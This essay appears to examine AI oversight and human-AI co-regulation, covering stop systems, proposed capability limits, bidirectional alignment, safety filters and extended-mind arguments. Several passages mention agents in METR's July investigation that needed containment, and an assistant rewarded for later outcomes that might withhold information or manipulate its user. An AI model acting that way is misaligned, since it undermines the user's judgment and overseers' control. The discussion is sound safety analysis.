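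OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company also built for stopping models. Once someone decides to intervene, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. Control Room is designed to stop the output if it goes down itself, so a fault should not leave an agent running that nobody can stop.

An engineer can check the 35 seconds with a clock, but it is much harder to think of a comparable test for the officer and her assistant. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how closely a person's decisions and the AI system's decisions move together over time. But a close match could mean either that the officer and the assistant work well together or that she copies whatever it recommends. A proper test might also take months, during which both could change.

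Limits also suit regulators, who can ask a company to show that it has them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

The advantage is real but easy to overstate. The 35 seconds are measured from the decision to intervene, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. A company can also test every safeguard separately without knowing whether they are enough together. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI says it hopes to build towards full safety cases, and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

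In January 2026, Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models, a detailed account of what it wants training to achieve. The company asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the current period. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie to the people responsible for it, sabotage their work or try to escape their control.

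Anthropic wants a model to accept correction whether or not it agrees, because training is imperfect and the model could have bad values without realizing it. In Russell's approach, the machine defers because it is unsure what people want, whereas Anthropic wants the model to defer even when it is sure. The constitution states this aim, but only testing can show how far a particular model has learned it.

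Under the same constitution, Claude should avoid encouraging reliance that users wouldn't endorse on reflection. So training the AI can include training it to be a better partner. An advocate of restraint could accept most of the worries about the grants office and conclude that Anthropic should train Claude to address them too.

### Limiting how far AI gets ahead of people

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for all the leading laboratories to adopt shared rules, so that cautious ones don't fall behind. A laboratory would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

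Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". On this view, AI needs limits even if it is trained well.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

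The proposal is still far from an enforceable limit. Altman and Brockman tie the first threshold to people's continued ability to monitor the models, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is harsh on the principle but reasonable about the current version, which doesn't set a numerical limit.

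The limit is also relative to human abilities, and Altman and Brockman would let it loosen as those abilities grow. Presumably it should tighten if those abilities decline. If millions of people lost the habit of checking evidence because AI did it for them, the gap between people and AI would widen without any change to the models. Perplexity wouldn't reflect this, because it measures only the model. To apply their principle, Altman and Brockman would also need a way to measure people's abilities.

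### The reply from co-regulation

Defenders of co-regulation can accept nearly all of this if they hold only the weak claim, that external constraint is not enough. Gutoreva and colleagues come close to this claim when they reject relying on "objective specification or capability limitation alone". The July agents had no users, so the case isn't evidence of how well constraint works where people and AI think together. But it does count against the strong claim, because those agents needed better isolation, monitoring and training.

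The grants office case is different. Training the AI without internet access would not have alerted the officer to the missing evaluation, and a stop system would not have helped because nobody had noticed anything to stop. Better training might have produced a more complete summary, but it wouldn't by itself have led her to open the sources again, so she would have been just as likely to miss the next omission.

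METR's own account of the July investigation contains a less obvious reply. The records were so numerous and long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". So even an inquiry into AI agents acting by themselves depended on people and AI thinking together. If the AI analysis had left out an important pattern, the investigators could have been in the same position as the grants officer with her summary. This gives people who care only about containment a reason to study how investigators work with AI, even though it doesn't make the software part of the investigators' minds. They could start by planting known incidents in the records and counting how many the investigators and their AI agents find together.

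## Positions in between: mutual adaptation and safety of the feedback loop

Some researchers agree with Gutoreva and colleagues that judging an AI system's safety requires studying its users too, but they don't claim that the system becomes part of anyone's mind. They include advocates of bidirectional alignment and engineers who want to add safety filters to AI systems.

### Adapting people as well as AI

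Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers from 2019 to early 2024. They found that researchers often treat alignment as a fixed, one-way task of making AI match people. They propose bidirectional alignment, which combines two connected processes. Aligning AI to humans means using what people specify to train, steer and customize AI. Aligning humans to AI means helping people to understand, criticize, work with and adapt to it. "Humans" here includes people who never use the system but are affected by it, such as the charity's applicants.

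In the grants office example, a developer might train the assistant to mention negative evaluations, and the charity might teach the officer what kinds of omissions to expect. Neither side of the debate is likely to object.

People can also adapt in ways that make things worse. Suppose the officer gradually lowers her idea of an adequate summary until the assistant's summaries meet it. She and the assistant now match better, and her satisfaction ratings go up. Shen and colleagues list a version of this problem among the weaknesses of aligning AI to preferences, because people's preferences adjust to their circumstances and so are an unreliable guide to what they really want. They therefore aim to align AI with human values instead, but they expect those to change with the use of AI too. Bidirectional alignment needs some way to tell good changes in people from bad ones, and its definition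 doesn't provide one.

There is also little evidence about how mutual adaptation works in practice. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in only seven. Another 23 had no adaptation, and only 11 of the 50 followed people beyond a single episode. Moghaddam and Alipour selected the works to cover a range of mechanisms, so these numbers don't describe the whole field. But the numbers still suggest that research on mutual adaptation is scarce, because Moghaddam and Alipour were looking for it.

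### How BiCA trains both partners

BiCA, short for Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment, is one of the few attempts to train both partners. *Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) tests it mainly on a navigation task, in which an AI has 80 steps to reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid with some squares blocked. The AI sees only the three-by-three area around it. Its partner sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as a compass direction or a number from one to four. The pair gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every step, five for a collision, and a small amount for each word.

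Each partner has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. The AI's policy uses what the AI sees, the latest message and a running memory to select whether to go forward, turn or stay put. The human policy uses the map, the AI's message and occasional guidance to select an action and a message.

The partners develop at least part of their code for communicating during training. A third component, the protocol generator, learns which message the AI should send based on the state of the task, the AI's uncertainty, its recent errors and whether its results are improving. It tries many codes early in training and settles on fewer later. Another component, the representation mapper, translates the human network's internal representation of the situation into the AI's, so that training can bring the two closer together. An instructor network learns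 when to give the human guidance.

Training then tries to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. Leaving out three smaller terms, it is:

loss = task loss + *λ*<sub>A</sub> × max(0, *D*<sub>A</sub> − *τ*<sub>A</sub>) + *λ*<sub>H</sub> × max(0, *D*<sub>H</sub> − *τ*<sub>H</sub>)

The task loss is lower when the pair scores better. *D*<sub>A</sub> is how far the AI's policy has moved from its starting point, and *τ*<sub>A</sub> is how far it may move without penalty. *D*<sub>H</sub> and *τ*<sub>H</sub> are the corresponding quantities for the human. Each partner's weight *λ* rises while its *D* is above its *τ* and falls while *D* is below *τ*. The omitted terms penalize complicated messages, mismatched representations and frequent interventions by the instructor.

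Li and Song measure the movement by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. To calculate it, one multiplies each action's new probability by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then adds up the results. Suppose the grants officer used to open the sources for half of her summaries and now opens them for only 10%. The divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. With a budget of 0.2, the loss would include a penalty on the 0.17 over budget.

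BiCA's most interesting idea for safety is its budget for the human, which at least treats change in the person as something to limit. Ordinary training from human feedback has no term for how much the AI changes its users, and the basic assistance game in Russell's work holds the person's preferences fixed.

But KL divergence measures only how much someone has changed, not whether the change is good. If the officer went from opening half of the sources to opening 90%, the divergence would also be 0.37. A strict budget would therefore discourage her from becoming more careful just as much as from becoming careless.

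It is also unclear how the budget would work with a real person. BiCA's training procedure adjusts both networks directly, but a developer can't adjust the officer. The developer could only record how she worked before she had an assistant, then train the assistant to behave in ways that keep her near that starting point.

### Does the result hold up?

BiCA reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts, compared with 70.3% for a baseline in which only the AI adapted. It also took fewer steps on average (53.8 rather than 59.7). Li and Song conclude that their results support a shift from one-way alignment to co-alignment, but this conclusion is much too strong.

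The "human" in the navigation task was a simulated network. It had a 10% chance of updating its messages when it received one from the AI or the instructor, and it sometimes garbled what it sent. Li and Song acknowledge that the lack of human participants is a limitation, and that 80-step episodes can't show how people and AI change each other over the long term.

The comparison is also unfair to the baseline. Besides holding the human fixed, Li and Song removed the protocol generator, the representation mapper and the instructor. BiCA's advantage of 15 percentage points could come from any of these changes. Perhaps a good code and an occasional hint would have helped just as much if the AI alone had adapted. To find out, someone would have to keep all the components and switch off only the human's learning.

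Li and Song report a 230% improvement in "mutual adaptation", from 27.2% to 89.6%, over a baseline built to prevent one partner from adapting. Some of the more dramatic figures, including this one, follow almost automatically from that set-up.

The most serious problem is in the ablation study, where Li and Song changed parts or settings of the system to see which ones mattered. The success rate ranged from 3.1% to 15.6% across 15 variants. Li and Song say these runs used the same environment and time limit as the main experiment, but they don't explain why the results are so much worse.

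These numbers are hard to reconcile with the headline result. If the standard version succeeds 85.5% of the time, each of the 15 changes lowered the success rate by about 70 percentage points or more. Raising or lowering the starting temperature, which controls how freely the system tries out codes, gave 15.6%. Loosening the budgets also gave 15.6%, and tightening them gave 6.3%. The standard settings would have to work only within an extremely narrow range. It is even stranger that the baseline reached 70.3% without three whole components.

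The ablation results have other oddities. Li and Song say they ran 100 episodes for each of five random starting points, but every success rate is a multiple of 1/32, which fits 32 episodes but not 500. They don't list the standard version for comparison. Four variants score exactly 0.500 on both of the study's measures of teamwork, which looks more like a default value than a measurement. One innocent explanation is that the variants had much less training than the main system, but Li and Song don't say so.

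The paper also reports that learned codes beat handcrafted ones by 84% and that BiCA was 23% more robust in unfamiliar conditions, but it has no table of results for either comparison. Until someone reproduces the main result and explains the ablations, the 85.5% figure is weak evidence even about simulated partners.

A successful replication would still not help solve the control problem, because both networks were trained toward the same goal and received the same reward. BiCA examines how partners that already share a goal can learn to coordinate. An AI system with a different goal could learn the code equally well.

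### Partners who haven't trained together

A known weakness of training two partners together is that they may develop conventions that only they share. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two players have to make one of three salads without talking, and each has to contribute an ingredient, so they fail if they choose different recipes. Agents succeeded every time with the partners they had trained with, but only 18.75% of the time with partners from other training runs. Some of these pairs failed even though both agents had learned to make the same salad.

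These agents used a different learning method from BiCA, without its budgets or its penalty on complicated messages, so the result may not apply exactly to BiCA. But BiCA's main results come from an AI working with the simulated human it trained with, and a real grants officer would be a new partner.

Biswas and colleagues avoid private codes by training agents in stages. One set of agents learns to adapt to simple partners that follow fixed, handwritten rules, and then its training stops. The final agent learns to work with this set. It practices with partners that respond to what it does, but they can't invent a code together because they never learn at the same time. The final agent succeeded in 82% of attempts with unfamiliar adaptive partners, compared with 63% for the same design trained only with the rule-based partners.

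They also tested it with 25 people, who each played with the new agent and with its strongest competitor. Pairs delivered the salad in 79.6% of episodes with the new agent and 52.0% with the competitor. Over a round of five episodes, success rose with the new agent but stayed flat with the competitor. This is a small study of a simple game, but it is much better evidence than BiCA's that an AI can learn to work with people who are adapting to it.

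The agent's learned behavior is less reassuring. In simulations where every partner could make every salad, the agent usually picked a recipe first, and its partner followed in 84% of the episodes in which the agent led. This is a sensible way to coordinate when all three salads are equally good. In the grants office, the same behavior would keep the pair well coordinated but hand the charity's decision to the assistant, because the assistant would settle on an applicant early and the officer would go along with it.

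### Shared values with a superintelligence

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, extend mutual adaptation to AI far beyond human ability. They argue that people can't simply impose their values on such a system, so people and superintelligence should shape the values of a common society together. They would still keep external oversight, with red lines and people making the final decision. They would also try to give AI self-awareness and empathy while people can still control it, so that it cares about people without being told to. They propose this framework without testing it in an experiment, and admit that nothing guarantees harmony. They don't resolve the hardest case, in which the superintelligence wants a value that people reject. Keeping the last word with people would mean that values are shared only as far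 as people agree, while giving it up would end human oversight.

### Judging the whole interaction but training only the AI

A developer can account for how a user changes without trying to train the user. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, after a workshop with 70 participants from machine learning and the social sciences. In their example, a programmer relies heavily on an AI assistant, becomes cautious after some wrong answers, and relaxes again as the assistant proves reliable. Standard training would rate each answer separately, but Chen and colleagues would rate the whole course of the work, including what the programmer does and how earlier exchanges affect later ones.

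Training would choose the AI's policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards *r*(*x*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>AI</sub>; history), where *x* is the current situation and *a*<sub>H</sub> and *a*<sub>AI</sub> are the actions of the person and the AI. The reward depends on both actions, but the developer adjusts only the AI. An assistant trained this way might ask a question or admit uncertainty because doing so leads to better code next week, even if the programmer would have preferred an immediate answer.

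The danger is that the AI may learn to manage its user. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a system rewarded for later results might withhold information or make the user sceptical because doing so improves those results. They see their approach as adding to other alignment work, including work on autonomous AI, not replacing it.

Adding up rewards also allows a gain in one good to make up for a loss in another. Forty excellent summaries could outweigh the officer losing her ability to check the forty-first. Someone who thinks the officer must never lose this ability needs to protect it with a constraint rather than include it as another reward in the sum.

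### Safety as a property of the loop

Control engineers are used to constraints of this kind, because they design systems such as aircraft and power grids that must avoid dangerous conditions. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) applies methods from control engineering to conversations between people and AI, and calls the result a human–AI systems theory.

Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish values from needs. Values are what the AI should promote as well as it can, and they can be traded off against each other. Needs are conditions that must always hold, such as not being injured or financially ruined. Under their definition, safety means meeting the person's critical needs at all times.

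An action can be harmless now and still make harm unavoidable later. A car speeding toward a traffic jam hasn't hit anything yet, but it may soon be too close to stop. In Bajcsy and Fisac's conversational example, a child asks a chatbot for help making food, and it replies "put the bowl in the microwave". The instruction is harmless in itself, but the child may be holding a metal bowl, so the chatbot should have specified a microwave-safe one.

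To analyse such cases, they describe the situation by a joint state with three parts:

- the state of the world, such as the applications, the evaluations and the charity's money;
- the AI's internal state, which includes the conversation so far and what the AI has inferred about its user;
- the person's internal state, which includes her beliefs and intentions.

The assistant's summary changes what the officer believes, her next question changes the assistant's picture of her, and what they do together changes the world. Neither can observe the whole joint state.

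The failure set contains all the states in which a critical need goes unmet. Since the AI can't read the officer's mind, it has to estimate this set. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest the estimate could come from rules set by designers, common sense learned from data, direct feedback from users, and needs inferred from a user's behaviour.

Designers also have to specify what the person might do. Bajcsy and Fisac call the behaviours the analysis covers "allowable". These could include everything a person is able to do, or leave out some reckless acts, such as knowingly microwaving metal. The AI is in a safe state if it has a strategy that avoids the failure set whatever allowable thing the person does. The analysis treats the person as an opponent who always picks the worst allowable behaviour, so designers don't have to estimate how likely each behaviour is.

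### What a safety filter guarantees

An AI designed only to avoid failure would be useless, since it could refuse to do anything. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore let an ordinary AI do the work and add a safety filter with three parts. The fallback policy acts only to avoid failure. The monitor predicts whether the fallback could still keep things safe after the AI's proposed next action. If the fallback could, the intervention scheme allows the action. Otherwise, it replaces the action with a safe one, such as the one given by the fallback policy.

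Their theorem guarantees that the interaction will never enter the failure set if it starts in a state that the monitor classifies as safe under the fallback. This holds for any ordinary AI behind the filter, however badly trained, and for any allowable behaviour by the person. The filter permits an action only if the fallback would still work afterwards, so a safe action is always available.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the assumptions. The monitor has to predict correctly, which requires a good model of how the person and the world respond, and the person has to stay within the allowable behaviours. The "failure set" in the theorem is the AI's own estimate, so the guarantee doesn't cover harms the AI fails to recognize. The fallback doesn't have to be very good, but a poor one makes the filter intervene more often.

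Bajcsy and Fisac expect that learned systems will provide only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. If people had 100 million conversations a week with a popular chatbot, a filter that failed in one conversation in a million would still fail 100 times a week. They also warn that someone could manipulate people by using a good model of how they respond.

### A worked example: growing reliance

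An invented example shows how a filter could deal with the officer's problem. Suppose her reliance on the assistant runs from 0 to 3, and the failure set is reliance 3, where she can no longer catch its errors. The assistant can either answer outright, which adds 1 to her reliance, or ask her to try first, which subtracts 1 unless her reliance is already 0.

She starts at 0 and asks a question. The assistant proposes to answer, which would take her to 1. The monitor checks whether the fallback, which is to ask her to try first, could still keep her from reaching 3. It could, so the filter lets the answer through. The same happens with her second question, which takes her to 2.

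When she asks a third question, the assistant again proposes to answer. This answer may be as accurate as the first two, and a developer who tested each answer separately would approve all three. But it would raise her reliance to 3, so the filter has to switch to the fallback. The assistant then asks her to try first, and her reliance drops to 1.

If she keeps asking questions, the assistant will alternate between answering and asking her to try. She will spend all her time at 1 or 2, near failure, because the filter intervenes only at the last moment.

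The guarantee also depends heavily on what she is allowed to do. Suppose she may refuse to try, and that refusing leaves her reliance unchanged. At 2, the assistant could keep asking her to try without ever answering. She would be safe by the definition, but she would probably look for another assistant. Now suppose she may take the question to a different chatbot, which adds 1. In the worst case, every question moves her closer to 3 whatever her own assistant does, so no starting point is safe and the theorem guarantees nothing.

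The filter would also have to estimate her reliance, which can't be measured directly. If it estimated her reliance at 1 when it was actually 2, it would let through the answer that raised it to 3. A designer who expected errors of up to one point could make the filter switch at an estimated 1 instead, but this would cause more interruptions for people who didn't need them.

Even this toy version is evidence against the strong claim that safety can't come from constraining the AI. Finding the danger requires looking at the person and the AI together, because the same answer is fine at 0 but not at 2. The remedy is still a limit on the assistant, which is usually the part a developer can change.

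The example supports the weaker claim just as clearly. A filter with full information about the assistant but none about the officer couldn't tell the third answer from the first. Someone also has to decide that her ability to catch errors is a critical need, and designers might overlook it.

### A filter on the racetrack

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested safety filters in a setting where failure is easier to define. 83 drivers used a realistic racing simulator, and failure meant leaving the track or touching another vehicle. The filter changed what the person did, rather than what an AI said. It received the driver's steering, throttle and braking, and could alter them before they reached the car.

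A conventional "last-resort" filter, like the one in the reliance example, does not intervene until the car is about to become impossible to save, and then takes over completely. Drivers can find the sudden takeover confusing. Oh and colleagues designed a gentler filter that starts earlier and makes the smallest change it can find that keeps the car safe.

Both filters use a learned estimate of the car's safety margin, which is how close the car would come to failure if the best available safety driver took over. The gentler filter requires each action to preserve at least 70% of the current margin. If the margin is 10, an action that leaves 8 goes through unchanged. If the driver's action would leave only 5, the filter compares 2,000 possible mixtures of that action and the fallback's action. Among the mixtures that leave a margin of at least 7, it picks the one closest to the driver's action.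 It can do this 30 times a second. On-screen arrows show the driver what the filter has changed.

Oh and colleagues divided the drivers into three groups with similar experience. The gentler filter assisted 29 drivers, the last-resort filter assisted 29, and 25 had no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with their group's filter, if any, and then for another five without help. During the middle session, all the drivers knew only that they might be getting AI assistance, so the unassisted group controlled for the effect of expecting it.

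With the gentler filter, drivers had almost no failures and left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. They also had fewer collisions, but this difference could have been due to chance. The lack of a clear difference may be partly because Oh and colleagues didn't prepare the filter for a hostile opponent. Doing so would have been a stricter choice about allowable behaviour. It would have made overtaking impossible by preventing drivers from racing side by side, where another car could always swerve into them.

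The two filters didn't differ significantly in safety, but they felt different to drive with:

| | Gentler filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average size of the change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The gentler filter stepped in more often but changed less. Its drivers reported feeling more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and not significantly less in control than those with no filter. They were also more satisfied than both other groups.

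This is good news for a racing driver but more ambiguous for someone like the grants officer, because these drivers felt in control while software was altering their actions almost a third of the time. A writing assistant that nudged her recommendations as smoothly might leave her equally satisfied and much less aware of its influence. The arrows let drivers see each correction, and an assistant would need to make its changes just as visible.

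The last session hinted at another problem. Drivers who had never had a filter kept getting faster, while both assisted groups became slower once they lost theirs. The differences weren't statistically significant, and 20 minutes is too short to learn much about skill. But Oh and colleagues think drivers may have relied on the filters and learned less as a result. The filters weren't designed to prevent this, because their failure set covered the track and the other cars but not the driver's ability. Oh and colleagues suggest adding a coach that gives drivers cues before the filter needs to act and leaves the steering and pedals to them.

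## Is an AI system part of its user's mind?

Gutoreva and colleagues hold that an AI system in sustained use is part of its user's cognition, though a safety filter can protect the grants officer even if no one settles whether this is true. Philosophers have proposed tests for such claims, and present-day assistants pass some and fail others.

### Is the assistant like Otto's notebook?

Clark and Chalmers didn't count everything that people use as part of the mind. They pointed to four features of Otto's notebook:

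- It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it.
- He can get at its contents easily.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- The entries are there because he consciously endorsed them in the past.

They were unsure whether the last feature is necessary.

The officer uses her assistant all day, so it meets the constancy criterion fairly well. But a developer can replace the model behind it overnight, whereas Otto's notebook changes only when he writes in it.

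Availability is less straightforward. The assistant answers in seconds, probably faster than Otto can find the right page. But Clark and Chalmers said that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the address was already in the notebook. When the officer asks which of two projects is stronger, the assistant usually composes a verdict on the spot, and might compose a different one if she worded the question differently. Since she can't have believed a verdict before it existed, it makes more sense to ask whether the assistant takes part in her reasoning than whether it holds her beliefs, except perhaps for any notes it keeps for her. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a separate category for such cases, between work that a person directs from within and processes that extend outside the person.

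The officer meets the condition of automatic endorsement because she accepts summaries without opening the sources, which is her worst habit. A more careful officer would not meet it. This is awkward for Gutoreva and colleagues, who want AI systems to prompt users to check important claims. The better this design works, the less the assistant resembles Otto's notebook. They could reply that people also check their own memories, for example by going back to see whether they locked the door, and those memories are still part of their minds. That seems right for occasional checks, but an officer who routinely checks the assistant is treating it as an outside source.

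The assistant clearly fails the test of past endorsement, because most of what it tells her is new to her. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* leaves this condition out and treats people's work with ChatGPT and search engines as examples of extended cognition. But if past endorsement isn't required, a person who has quick access to the internet and trusts what is on it might count as believing much of it before reading any of it.

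### Integration by degrees

The notebook test requires an outside thing to do what the brain does. Later defenders of the extended mind dropped this requirement. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), "second wave" theorists such as Richard Menary and John Sutton hold that a tool can extend the mind by adding something the brain lacks. This view fits AI better, since nobody can compare 5,000 grant applications from memory.

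The philosopher Richard Heersmink went on to treat integration as a matter of degree, with several dimensions. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues use his dimensions to argue that System 0, the AI that filters information before a person starts thinking, extends the mind. The officer's assistant might score like this:

| Dimension | What it measures | The officer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Whether information goes one way or both ways | High, since her edits shape its next draft |
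| Reliability | Whether she can count on having access | High, apart from outages |
| Durability | How long the relationship lasts | High for the service, lower for any one model |
| Trust | How readily she takes its information as true | High, probably too high |
| Procedural transparency | How little attention she needs to operate it | High, since she writes to it as she would to a colleague |
| Informational transparency | How easily she understands what it gives her | High for the wording, low for why it left something out |
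| Individualization | How closely it fits her in particular | Moderate, since it may keep notes on her but shares its model with many other users |
| Transformation | How much using it has changed her own abilities | Possibly high, partly because she has lost practice |

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues conclude that scoring high on many dimensions at once is enough to make AI part of a person's cognitive architecture, though they say they can't fully justify this approach in their paper. The dimensions help describe how dependent someone has become, but they include no threshold at which a tool becomes part of the mind.

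An accountant who has worked for the same client for 20 years would also score high on nearly all of these tests. Clark and Chalmers suggested that a person's beliefs might indeed be embodied in a secretary or an accountant. But an accountant can hold all of a client's beliefs about her money and still steal it. So even if the assistant passed every test, the officer would need to know whether it was acting in her interests.

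### The coupling objection

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa published the best-known objection to the extended mind in 2001. They argued that it is a mistake to count a thing as part of a mind just because it is closely coupled to one. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) calls this mistake the "coupling/constitution fallacy". For example, the officer's heart and brain constantly influence each other, and she couldn't think without her heart, but her heart doesn't do any of her thinking.

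Defenders of the extended mind reply that they never relied on coupling alone, and that an outside thing counts as part of the mind because of the role it plays. The heart supplies the brain with blood, whereas the address in Otto's notebook explains why he walks to 53rd Street. Under the test in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026), the outside resource must be consistently available and play the same role as an internal cognitive process.

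This answers the charge of fallacy, but it moves the dispute to what counts as the same role. Adams and Aizawa hold that thoughts have meaning in themselves, while marks on paper mean something only because people treat them as meaningful. If so, the notebook doesn't do what memory does. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes that AI becomes part of a user's mind when the two adapt to each other, the AI does the same job as the mental process, and each causally affects the other. It argues that anyone who disagrees must either reject functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, or name something that such a system still lacks.

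One could argue that an AI system isn't part of its user's mind because it lacks feeling. *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* (2008) defines a mental state as a felt state, such as a migraine. By this definition, a tool can help a person think without being part of that person's mind. But much of what the brain does to recognize a face or find a word isn't felt either, so the definition would also exclude a lot of what psychologists study.

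Philosophers still disagree about the extended mind thesis after 25 years. Tyler Brooke-Wilson, a philosopher at Yale, told Communications of the ACM that the thesis has had little impact on the practice of cognitive science, and that very few people now model notebooks as extensions of their owners' minds. He suggested renaming System 0 "System Beta" to show that it works outside human cognition.

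### Clark on generative AI

Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). According to the summary in *Doom Researching* (2026), he argues that AI systems can in principle be parts of an extended mind. He also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", the critical habits people need so that delegating their thinking helps them rather than making them worse at thinking.

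*Doom Researching* compares two researchers, one who asks AI to find a reference and one who lets it decide which questions matter. The second is more closely integrated with the AI but has worse hygiene, so close integration doesn't show that the arrangement is healthy.

Clark's position partly supports Gutoreva and colleagues' claim about the mind, but it doesn't help their case against external constraint. People inspect food before they eat it because it will become part of them, and an assistant that will become part of the officer's mind deserves the same caution.

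### Outside, around or inside the person

Three recent accounts each place AI differently in relation to the user's mind. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) place it outside, as a System 3 added to the familiar fast and slow systems. They define System 3 as external, automated, data-driven and responsive in real time, and write that it "exists outside the self".

They worry most about cognitive surrender, in which someone adopts an AI system's answer without evaluating it. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while keeping control of the rest. In their experiments, people often followed a chatbot even when it was wrong.

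Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues object that cognitive surrender is just deference, which people also show toward a confident doctor. They expect a human adviser would produce much the same results, which is plausible, though they don't test it. They also call System 3 self-defeating, since people can't surrender to a part of their own mind. This objection fails because Shaw and Nave explicitly place System 3 outside the self. A better criticism is that their account fits someone who chooses to consult a chatbot but not someone whose search results AI has already filtered.

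The second account treats AI as part of people's environment. Branda introduced the term "Thinkframes" for AI-shaped environments that guide how groups of people pay attention, interpret and judge. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues report that Cassinadri, who developed the idea, thinks these environments influence individual minds but are not part of them. The main danger is that people start to think alike. If 500 charities used similar assistants, they might all come to favour the same kind of project, even if every officer checked every source.

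Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues prefer to place AI inside the person, as System 0. They argue that people mostly share their environment, while AI adapts to each user. But personalization doesn't settle whether AI is inside the person, because something can be fitted to one person and still be outside them, as a tailored suit is.

The officer could experience all three in one morning. Her news feed filters what she sees, she accepts a summary without checking it, and her recommendation ends up sounding like everyone else's. The more useful difference between the accounts is in the remedies they suggest, which are more careful users for surrender and a greater variety of sources and systems for uniform thinking. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues think neither remedy is enough on its own, because AI can also change people from the inside.

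### Cognitive colonization

This is the danger they call cognitive colonization, in which outsiders' goals become part of a person's own thinking. Suppose people who rate an assistant's answers during training like confident recommendations. The assistant then learns to favour projects with simple, measurable results, because it can write about them more confidently. The officer's case would be colonization if it met four conditions:

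- **Outside direction.** The developer's training, not the officer's own judgment, set the preference for measurable results.
- **Incorporation.** She takes the preference up as her own and applies it even when the assistant is off.
- **Opacity.** She can't tell, when she uses the assistant, that it is steering her in this way.
- **Misalignment.** She would reject the preference if she thought it over.

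Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues present colonization as a theoretical idea that researchers have not yet isolated. They are also inconsistent about the condition of incorporation. Their summary table describes it as above, but in the main text they require the AI system itself to have become an extension of the person's mind. The difference matters a good deal, because a student can absorb a lecturer's prejudice and keep it for life without the lecturer becoming part of the student's mind.

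Colonization is a serious problem for the idea that AI is part of the self, even though the people who raise it accept something close to that idea. If a component can be fully integrated and still serve its maker's goals, making AI part of the officer doesn't make it safe for her. It may make her less safe, because there is no obvious outside authority for her to refuse. Somebody would have to examine what the developer trained the assistant to do, and the developer is still outside her however closely the assistant is integrated.

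### How can part of a person threaten that person?

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues acknowledge that if AI is part of the officer, as their view holds, it is odd to say that it threatens her. They answer that a component threatens a person when it regularly produces judgments that the person would reject on reflection. Everyone already has such components. For example, a manager may have an unconscious bias against older applicants and sincerely want to be rid of it.

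This part of the answer works, but it makes AI seem no different from any other bad habit. They say AI is a colonizer and an unconscious bias isn't because fast, intuitive thinking is native, meaning it is realized in the biological brain, while AI is only integrated. They compare AI to a naturalized citizen, who is a full citizen but became one by a different route. Even a child who grew up with AI would have integrated it without making it native.

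The distinction between native and non-native parts of the mind doesn't pick out the right cases. Propaganda that someone absorbed at school counts as native because it is now in the brain, although a government put it there for its own purposes. Otto's notebook isn't native, but it contains only what Otto wanted to remember. It is also strange for defenders of the extended mind to give the brain special status, since the original argument for the extended mind was that location shouldn't matter.

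A simpler explanation is that the threat comes from who controls the component. A colonial governor is a problem because he answers to a foreign government, wherever he was born. Similarly, the developer can keep changing the assistant after the officer comes to depend on it, and may do so for reasons she doesn't share. This explains what is troubling about colonization without requiring the assistant to be part of her mind, and it applies equally well to a trusted adviser with a hidden employer.

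### Who wrote the postcard?

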